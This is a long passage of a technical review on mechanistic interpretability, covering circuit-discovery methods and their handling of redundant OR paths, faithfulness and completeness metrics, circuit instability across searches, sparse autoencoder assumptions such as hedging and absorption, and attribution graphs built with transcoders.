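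In a toy model from Chen and colleagues, two heads each write 1, so a later unit receives x = 2 when both are on. The unit computes max(0, x − 1) for AND and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR. At x = 2, the slope is 1 for AND and 0 for OR, so EAP gives both heads a full score under AND and a score of zero under OR.

EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted states. If both heads in the toy model move together from 1 to 0, x falls from 2 to 0, and the slope is 1 for half of that path under both OR and AND. Each head therefore scores 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. EAP-IG would detect both branches of the OR, but its scores would not distinguish OR from AND. The ranking also doesn't reflect whether the second branch adds anything once the first is in the circuit.

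*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a task in which Pythia models copy a token from an earlier sequence. In models above 160M parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. According to the paper, one problem is that ranking edges separately can select disconnected edges, which do not form a working path from input to output.

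### Learned masks

The third approach, used by Subnetwork Probing and Edge Pruning, gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1. An edge carries its clean activation at 1, its corrupted activation at 0, and a mixture of the two in between. Training adjusts all the values together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty favours smaller circuits. After training, the method rounds each value to 0 or 1.

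Because many edges change at once, training can respond to joint effects, and no step requires the scores to add. The assumption is instead in the goal of finding one smallest set that is sufficient for the behaviour. Under the OR rule, either A or B alone is sufficient, so the penalty removes one of them even though both are active in the intact model.

### What each method recovers

Chen and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on a one-layer transformer with two heads, set up to follow each rule in turn. All three methods found both heads under the sum rule, whether they used noising or denoising. The table shows how many heads each method found under the other rules.

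| Method | AND, noising | OR, noising | AND, denoising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Edge Pruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Where ACDC found only one head, the search order determined which. In Edge Pruning, it depended on the initial mask values.

Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to lose OR branches. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output contains every AND edge, every sum edge and only one edge from each OR. A second edge from the same OR makes the circuit larger without changing its output.

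Their remedy is to search in both directions, keep the two circuits the same size, and compare them:

- An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND.
- An edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR.
- An edge found by both belongs to a sum.

In the paper's toy results, this rule is exact only for EAP. ACDC and Edge Pruning keep one OR edge under noising and both under denoising, so the edge found in both circuits would receive the wrong label. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it contains sum edges that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule wrongly labels them AND.

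Chen and colleagues then applied the combined search to GPT-2 small on IOI, greater-than and a grammatical agreement task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, especially with EAP. With ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits reproduced the model's output about as well as the noising circuits. With EAP, they reproduced it much better, as expected if noising alone misses every OR edge.

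The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with each method and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For the IOI task, the table shows how many more edges differed, on average, between two noising circuits than between two combined circuits.

| Circuit size | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
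| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

An arbitrary choice between OR branches would produce this pattern, since EAP never makes such a choice. The Edge Pruning figures are weaker evidence because its combined mask averages two trained masks, which reduces random variation with or without OR branches.

The proportions of the three relations depended heavily on the method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and sum edges. EAP found far fewer OR edges than the other kinds, and Edge Pruning found mostly sum edges, with few AND or OR edges. We therefore cannot use these proportions to estimate how common redundancy is in GPT-2. In the ACDC circuit for IOI, OR edges into a component almost always came from heads with the same role, while AND edges usually came from heads with different roles.

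### Interactions that change sign

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit can be represented as a combination of the three relations. Under each rule in the toy model, switching a component on can raise the output or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Some heads in GPT-2 small can either raise or lower the output. For example, the effect of backup head 11.2 changes sign without the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same reversal in negative name mover 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference but raises it by 0.27 without the name movers.

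A fourth rule shows how the labels can fail. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is on, and 0 otherwise. If both start on, switching either one off changes the output by 1, and if both start off, switching either one on does the same. ACDC would keep both edges in both directions, so the comparison would label them as a sum, even though changing A and B together has no effect.

This rule equals OR minus AND. The three relations can describe any pattern of on and off states if weights can be negative and the same component can be in several relations at once. The claim holds in that broad sense, but A then belongs to both an OR and an AND, so no single label for its edge is correct.

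### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers usually judge a finished circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26-head IOI circuit, the average logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the original difference.

They introduced completeness to check for missing components. A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both, whichever circuit heads those are. In symbols, if C is the circuit, M the model, K any subset of C and F the average logit difference, then

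**|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|**

should be small for every K. Many later studies, including Chen and colleagues', use a simpler test. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that performance collapses. This tests only the case where K is all of C.

Faithfulness and completeness can disagree in either direction. Suppose the full model outputs 1 and a proposed circuit contains A but omits B.

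| Rule | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under OR, the circuit is perfectly faithful but fails the removal test, because B still produces the output. Under AND, it passes the removal test but cannot perform the task.

The IOI circuit has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues built a smaller version without the backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference differed from the full model's by 0.1, a smaller gap than their full circuit had. But when they removed whole groups of heads from both, the model did much better than the smaller circuit, which showed that the circuit was missing components. Their full circuit passed that test and a test with random subsets, but a search for the worst subset found a discrepancy of 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

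### Ablating the whole IOI circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used noising to ablate the circuit's 26 heads, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together, on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. If we treat each set as one component, the interaction in the group decomposition is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values.

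Once the circuit was gone, ablating the other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.08. These heads push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is missing, although they help it when the circuit is intact. A negative term could also mean that the other heads depend on the circuit, as under the AND rule, but then ablating them would have had no effect without the circuit.

This limits what a faithfulness score can show. The gap between the circuit and the full model, here 1.44, is the effect of ablating everything outside the circuit while the circuit is still working. If effects were additive, a researcher could subtract this gap from the total of 3.68 and predict that removing the circuit would have an effect of 2.24. The measured effect was more than twice as large.

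The effects of helpful and harmful heads among the 118 omitted heads can also cancel out, so a small gap would not show that each omitted head is unimportant.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the measurement

The gap of 1.44 is about three times the 0.46 that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. They used mean ablation and kept each head only at the token positions where the circuit needed it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patched in activations from individual corrupted prompts at every position.

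Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already tested such choices on this circuit. They measured faithfulness as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retained.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher |
| Use resampled activations instead of means | Lower |
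| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

The median score was well over 100% with edge ablation at specific positions, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when a circuit omits components that reduce this preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit of learned features that reached 348%. As the circuit grew, its faithfulness approached 100%, but it rose and fell along the way.

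The order of averaging and dividing matters because the full model's logit difference is small on some prompts. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which the IOI circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

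Other choices, such as how to ablate an edge, change what the experiment measures. One of the compiled Tracr models contains an edge that carries only token positions. Those positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the program needs. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

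The prompts used for the search also affect how faithful the circuit is. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that EAP found on IOI sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. A circuit found on sentences with filler text scored 0.33 on the original two-person sentences, better than the 0.07 of the circuit found on those sentences.

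### Circuits that change from one search to the next

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced some of this instability to the scores themselves. In GPT-2 small, they measured the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation added noise to effects that already varied.

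They then repeated full circuit searches on 100 datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8.

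Very different circuits can be equally faithful. Méloux and colleagues tried seven search settings on the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Six of them gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts, but one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit.

Redundancy is one possible explanation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it by checking whether different circuits were interchangeable. They ran ACDC on the copying task with rarer and more common tokens, and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits differed in structure, but edges that appeared only for one range of token frequencies also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most frequency ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that greedy pruning picks from interchangeable sets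 of edges, and that small differences in the data can change the choice. This is the same order problem as in the OR example, but it affects a whole circuit.

They had to test the selected edges alone to see this. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, which restores connections the search had removed. Keeping those edges raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

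Mahale's results show that different circuits are not always interchangeable. He searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of published settings, varying the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric and other choices. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and agreement between two circuits on which prompts they answered correctly was barely above chance. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Even among pairs of the same size, 27% differed in whether early, middle or late layers dominated.

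Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and threshold fixed for each model, while Mahale changed both. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits that small were little better than chance at choosing between the names, so differences among them are weak evidence about how GPT-2 performs the task. But agreement on individual prompts was also close to chance among his larger, more accurate circuits.

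### Learning nested sets

A ranking based on separate scores cannot take account of what is already in the circuit. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking on whole sets instead. Every component starts with a score of zero, and each training step then works as follows:

1. Choose a circuit size k at random.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to k, by adding the same constant to every score and applying a sigmoid function.
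3. Run the model with each component's clean and corrupted activations mixed according to its mask value.
4. Adjust all the scores to preserve the original behaviour better.

The same scores are used for every circuit size, so the final ranking defines a series of nested circuits. On the circuit leaderboard of the MIB benchmark, the edge version scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best method. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

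This is a large improvement on the benchmark's measure, which is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where the full model has a faithfulness of 1. Circuits that matched the model at every size would score only about 1, so the measure does not reward an exact match. An average of 5.6 means that many of the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits, and they add a second measure based on how often a circuit favours the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. On that measure, their method scores higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

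Training on whole sets of components lets the method account for joint effects, but its objective measures only how well the circuit performs when the remaining components are corrupted. Under the OR rule, once A is in the circuit, adding B does not improve that performance. B may still rank highly at first, because the first step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, the same ranking as integrated gradients, which credits both branches in the toy model. Nothing in the objective keeps B's rank high in later steps. Neither benchmark measure penalises a circuit for omitting a backup, so a high score is evidence that the circuit performs the task well, not that it is complete. Chen and colleagues' combined search addresses redundancy more directly, because its denoising half credits each branch of an OR for restoring the output on its own.

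## Learning separate features with sparse dictionaries

Even a complete circuit of attention heads can be hard to interpret, because one head or neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap and each neuron responds to several of them. A single input token can also play several roles. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in a syllogism, where the token is a name, the subject of a premise and a logical variable. Attributing the model's answer to the token does not show which role mattered.

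Researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to find the direction for a particular concept, but only if they know the concept in advance and have labelled examples. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain behaviours nobody had anticipated, so in *Sparse Feature Circuits* they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations.

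### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector a into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from that list:

- f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
- â = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given input. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the bias b_dec is a constant that the decoder always adds. Training minimises

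**loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(f) + αL_aux.**

The squared error ‖a − â‖² measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. S(f), weighted by λ, penalises feature activity and is often the L1 norm, which is the sum of the feature activations. TopK SAEs replace this penalty by keeping only the k largest activations. Some designs add L_aux, weighted by α, to discourage features that never activate.

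This loss depends only on activations at one point in the model, not on labels, model outputs or interventions. A low loss is therefore evidence for only some of the properties researchers usually want a feature to have.

| Assumption | Where it comes from | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An activation is close to a sum of a few directions | The loss | Measure the reconstruction error and the number of active features |
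| Concepts occur separately often enough to learn them apart | The user | Vary how often known concepts occur together |
| Each feature stands for one concept | The user | Check whether a description of the feature predicts when it activates |
| Changing a feature changes only its own concept | The user | Change the feature and measure several concepts |

Averages can hide failures of the one-concept assumption. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of total activation were less interpretable than others and more likely to have near-duplicates. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation. Those ten barely affect a score that weights all features equally, although they appear in many explanations. Zhang and Wang also stress that a clean set of features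 is not enough for causal use, because later layers determine what effect each feature has.

### Sparsity and statistical independence

Sparsity and statistical independence are separate properties, though people sometimes describe sparse features as independent. In *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, Bénichou and Saito study a process that generates a list of n numbers, with a 1 in one random position and 0 everywhere else. The lists are sparse, but the positions are not independent. With n = 10, each position is on 10% of the time, so two independent positions would be on together 1% of the time, but here they never are. For n greater than 2, Bénichou and Saito prove that no invertible linear transformation makes the coordinates independent. Some of the transformations that come closest leave no zeros in any list.

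Features can also be independent without being sparse. If 100 features are each active on half of all inputs, independently of one another, about 50 are active on a typical input.

The confusion between sparsity and independence may have historical roots. *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence* points out that Olshausen and Field, whose 1990s work on sparse coding preceded modern SAEs, chose representations for their sparsity but also assumed independent coordinates. The SAE loss has no term for independence. Its L1 penalty adds up each feature's activation separately, so the average penalty is the same whether two features are active on the same inputs or on different ones.

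### When concepts occur together

Correlated concepts cause problems through the reconstruction error. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate this with two concepts, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. They train an SAE with only one feature. Ideally, this feature would learn concept 1, which is present in 25% of inputs, and ignore concept 2.

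| Relation between the concepts | Chance of concept 2 when concept 1 is present | Chance of concept 2 when concept 1 is absent | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Concept 1 alone |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Concept 1 plus some of concept 2, if the penalty was weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Concept 1 minus some of concept 2 |

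Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. Even in the independent case, the decoder bias learned 0.2 of concept 2, its average presence.

A small calculation shows why mixing lowers the loss. Suppose that concept 1 occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with concept 2 in another 10%, and that concept 2 never occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues use the same probabilities to plot the loss of an SAE whose single feature has one direction for both encoding and decoding. Leaving out biases and the penalty, the squared errors are:

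| Feature's direction | Concept 1 alone | Both concepts | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.957 × concept 1 + 0.290 × concept 2 | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

The mixture is slightly worse on the common case and much better on the rarer one, so the average error falls by about 30%.

In both correlated cases, widening the dictionary to two features removed the problem, and the SAE learned the two true directions. In the hierarchical case, a second feature leads to a different error, absorption, in which a general feature stops activating when a more specific one is present. For example, a feature for US cities might fail to activate on New York because New York has its own feature.

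A stronger penalty worked only when the correlation was positive and weak enough. In that case, a mixed feature also activates when concept 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In the hierarchical case, concept 2 never occurs alone, so mixing it in causes no extra activations. A negative component also causes no extra activations, so a stronger penalty did not help when the correlation was negative.

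Hedging makes it harder to control concepts separately, even when features don't interact. In the hierarchical experiment, the feature contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1, so steering it to add 4 units of concept 1 would also add about 1 unit of concept 2.

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for indirect signs of hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared it with a copy trained equally long without them. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose some of what the new features represent. This loss was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above the random baseline at 65,536. In a separate test, they added a single feature, which responded to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost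 most to it responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider, so no width minimizes both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which also require smaller subsets of their features to reconstruct the input, reduce absorption but increase hedging. Chanin and colleagues reweighted the parts of the Matryoshka loss so that the two errors partly cancelled, which improved most of their benchmark scores on Gemma-2-2B. They do not expect a single weighting to remove both errors for every feature.

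*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports the same pattern in another artificial dataset. A correlated concept leaked into the features for four others. The sign of the leak matched the sign of the correlation, and the leak disappeared when the correlation was zero. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), stronger correlations improved reconstruction for almost every type of SAE but made the features worse at detecting known concepts. Correlation had a smaller effect in this benchmark than superposition or hierarchical concepts did.

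### The geometry behind each design

Assumptions come from the encoder as well as the training data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's formula restricts which regions of activation space a feature can be active in. A feature can isolate a concept only if the concept fits one of those regions.

| Type of SAE | Region where a feature is active | Assumption about concepts |
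|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | A set of pyramid-like regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | An area defined by distance to learned reference points | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

To test the flat-boundary assumption, Hindupur and colleagues made two-dimensional clusters of points at different distances from the origin, each cluster representing a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs reached a perfect F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. SpaDE, which the researchers designed for such cases, scored 1.0 on both.

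One test of the equal-dimension assumption used five clusters that had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE uses the same number of features, k, on every input, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. A value of k suited to the lowest-dimensional cluster therefore represents the higher-dimensional ones badly.

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can find different concepts because their designs differ. SpaDE's distance assumption can also fail, so Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best choice in general. They also studied only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be positive, in the past tense and about science at once.

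### Four concepts in the same sentence

Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Voice and tense each had two values, sentiment had three and domain had four. To make two values correlate, such as positive sentiment and science, they repeated training sentences that contained both. They then trained several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One type, the SSAE, learns from the difference in activations between paired sentences that differ in some concepts.

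The first scores were correlational. Each was an average, over all concept values, of the correlation between the value and the feature whose activation tracked it best. Supervised probes scored higher than SAEs until the correlation between concepts reached 0.9. The scores of probes and SpaDE held steady up to a between-concept correlation of 0.5, and those of SSAEs up to 1.0.

More detailed scores suggested that the SAEs had separated the concepts well. Most features helped predict only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover all four concepts from the features. The main shortcoming was that each concept was spread over many features, so a classifier typically needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might change its concept too little but would have little effect on the other concepts.

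To test this, they set the best feature for each concept value to five times its maximum activation in the training data. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the output. They then used probes on the final layer to measure every concept value.

The table gives the average selectivity (intended change divided by total unintended change) for each type of SAE. It also gives an independence score, which is the change in a concept from steering its own feature divided by the total change in that concept from steering the features for other concepts.

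| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M selectivity | Pythia-70M independence | Gemma-2-2B selectivity | Gemma-2-2B independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

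Each selectivity score compares one intended change with the sum of seven to nine unintended ones, so reading it as a percentage makes the results look worse than they are. With eight unintended changes, a score of 0.5 means that each was, on average, a quarter the size of the intended one, which is still a substantial side effect. Some individual features scored much higher, up to 1.29.

Correlation between concepts in the SAE's training data does not explain the result. Average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons, and the pattern of side effects looked similar at both levels. Hedging may contribute, but steering affected several concepts even when they were barely correlated in the training data.

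Interactions do not explain it either, since the effects of steering with two features were almost perfectly additive. Mueller and colleagues checked this for positive sentiment and for science, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation. This wide range makes a high R² easier to obtain, so small interactions could have gone undetected.

Additive effects and poor selectivity are easy to reconcile if the later layers are roughly linear on these sentences. Suppose steering adds the direction d₁ with strength s₁ and d₂ with strength s₂, and let w be the direction that determines the score for some concept. The score then changes by

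**s₁(w · d₁) + s₂(w · d₂).**

The two effects add regardless of the values of w · d₁ and w · d₂. Separate control also requires w · d₁ to be zero for every concept except the one that feature 1 represents. The SAE loss does not involve w, so training does not push those products towards zero.

### Making features nearly orthogonal

One proposed remedy is to reduce the overlap between the features' directions. If two directions overlap, steering along one also changes how strongly the activation points along the other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves that, in a linear model of the problem, a bound on this unintended effect shrinks with the average squared overlap between features. The overlap cannot reach zero when a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, but training can reduce it.

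In one experiment, researchers continued training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 65,536 features, adding a penalty on overlap between feature directions. They then inserted the SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on maths problems. To test the effect of the penalty, they found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another whenever it was active, across 3,960 combinations of names and problems. The new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% with no penalty. Accuracy on the maths problems did not change significantly.

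Weaker penalties gave mixed results. Ideally, a swap would change the name and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. The share of the original answer preserved, in order, was 0.763 with no penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. The model had also adapted to the SAE during fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that training can make a model easier to edit, not that the original model kept its concepts apart. The test was also favourable, because a person's name in a maths problem does not affect the calculation.

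Orthogonal directions do not guarantee separate control. The two features in the earlier sentiment and tense example could be at right angles and still each change both scores, because the effects also depend on how later layers process the activation.

### Finding a feature and predicting its effect

Mueller and colleagues scored features by how well their activations tracked each concept, a common way to find features, and used the scores to choose which ones to steer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why such a score may be of little use for predicting the effect of changing the feature.

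In the simplest example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates of the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, yet changing that coordinate alone has no effect. Ordinary data cannot reveal this, because the coordinates never differ. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they do not vary across natural prompts, observed activations and outputs cannot determine even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about how the model responds.

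A gradient supplies the missing information because it measures how the output would respond to a small change. Guo and colleagues compared gradient and regression predictions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on 11 tasks. For features that one discovery method had selected, the median gradient effect was 2.8 to 4.6% of the size of the regression slope, depending on the model. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the regression.

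The regression's figures are below 50% partly because the comparison used only each feature's activation at the last token and counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a noticeable effect when ablated, but the regression predicted an effect at or near zero, nearly always because the feature was never active at the last token. Regressions that averaged over all positions removed most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

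The gradient predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly and usually gave the right sign when steering was as strong as the feature's maximum activation. At five times that strength, however, its error exceeded half the predicted effect for most features. Mueller and colleagues found nearly additive effects at a similar strength, but they measured concepts with linear probes, while Guo and colleagues measured the probability of an answer. Whether a feature's effects look linear may therefore depend on what is measured, as it does for whole components.

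### From features to circuits

Despite these problems, learned features have become common units for building circuits. Marks and colleagues write each activation as the SAE's weighted sum of features plus an error vector for what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The total equals the original activation, so the model behaves as before, but they can ablate each feature or error separately. They use gradients to estimate the effect of each feature and error, as in searches for circuits of heads, and keep those with the largest estimated effects.

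In tests on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed for half of it. The corresponding numbers in Gemma-2-2B were 500 and 50,000. This comparison is biased in favour of features, because each error term counts as one unit but is a whole vector that can carry many unexplained signals. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely damaged performance.

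MLPs also complicate feature circuits. A feature in one layer affects later features partly through the MLPs between them, and an MLP's response to one signal depends on the others it receives. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It is trained like an SAE, except that it takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. It learns new weights, whereas parameter decomposition splits up the model's existing weights.

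In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained one with 10 million features for an 18-layer model, and others with up to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original model was wrong or very confident.

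Since half of the predictions changed, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections before they trace a circuit. For each prompt, they:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features, plus an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.
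4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to each later feature and to the output.

The corrected model's activations and outputs exactly match the original's on that prompt, but they would match no matter how poor the transcoder was, because the error terms supply whatever it misses.

The contributions form an attribution graph. The edge from a feature s to a later feature t has the value a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the linear paths from s to t. The edges into t, plus any bias, add up to the input of t. Ameisen and colleagues then prune the graph, typically to about a tenth of its nodes.

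### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graph's edges add up because the procedure removes or freezes the steps that would mix them, so this additivity is not a finding about the model. The one remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that each feature's input must exceed for the feature to activate. Suppose two earlier features each contribute 0.6 to a feature with a threshold of 1. Its input is 1.2, and removing either contribution switches it off, as under an AND rule. If they each contribute 1.2, removing either one leaves the feature active, as under an OR rule. In both cases, the graph assigns half of the input to each earlier feature.

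| Part of the model | How the graph treats it | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Frozen at their original values | Why a head attends to a token, or how a feature changes where it attends |
| Normalisation denominators | Frozen at their original values | How a change in one contribution rescales all the others |
| Unexplained MLP output | Fixed error terms with no incoming edges | What produced the error, or how it would change after an intervention |
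| Inactive features | Omitted | Features that other features suppress, and backups that have not yet activated |

In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues report a similar failure on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified that option as correct. For an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the request were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

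Omitting inactive features can hide the main cause of an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and its features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher has to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, but the graph does not show them by default.

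In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add the results to attribution graphs. In the basic calculation, each contribution to an attention score comes from a pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to, so the number of possible contributions grows with the square of the number of features.

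Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with interventions in the original model. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature on the second. Changes to the corrected replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, possibly because the replacement model does not recompute normalisation.

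### The case for an imperfect approximation

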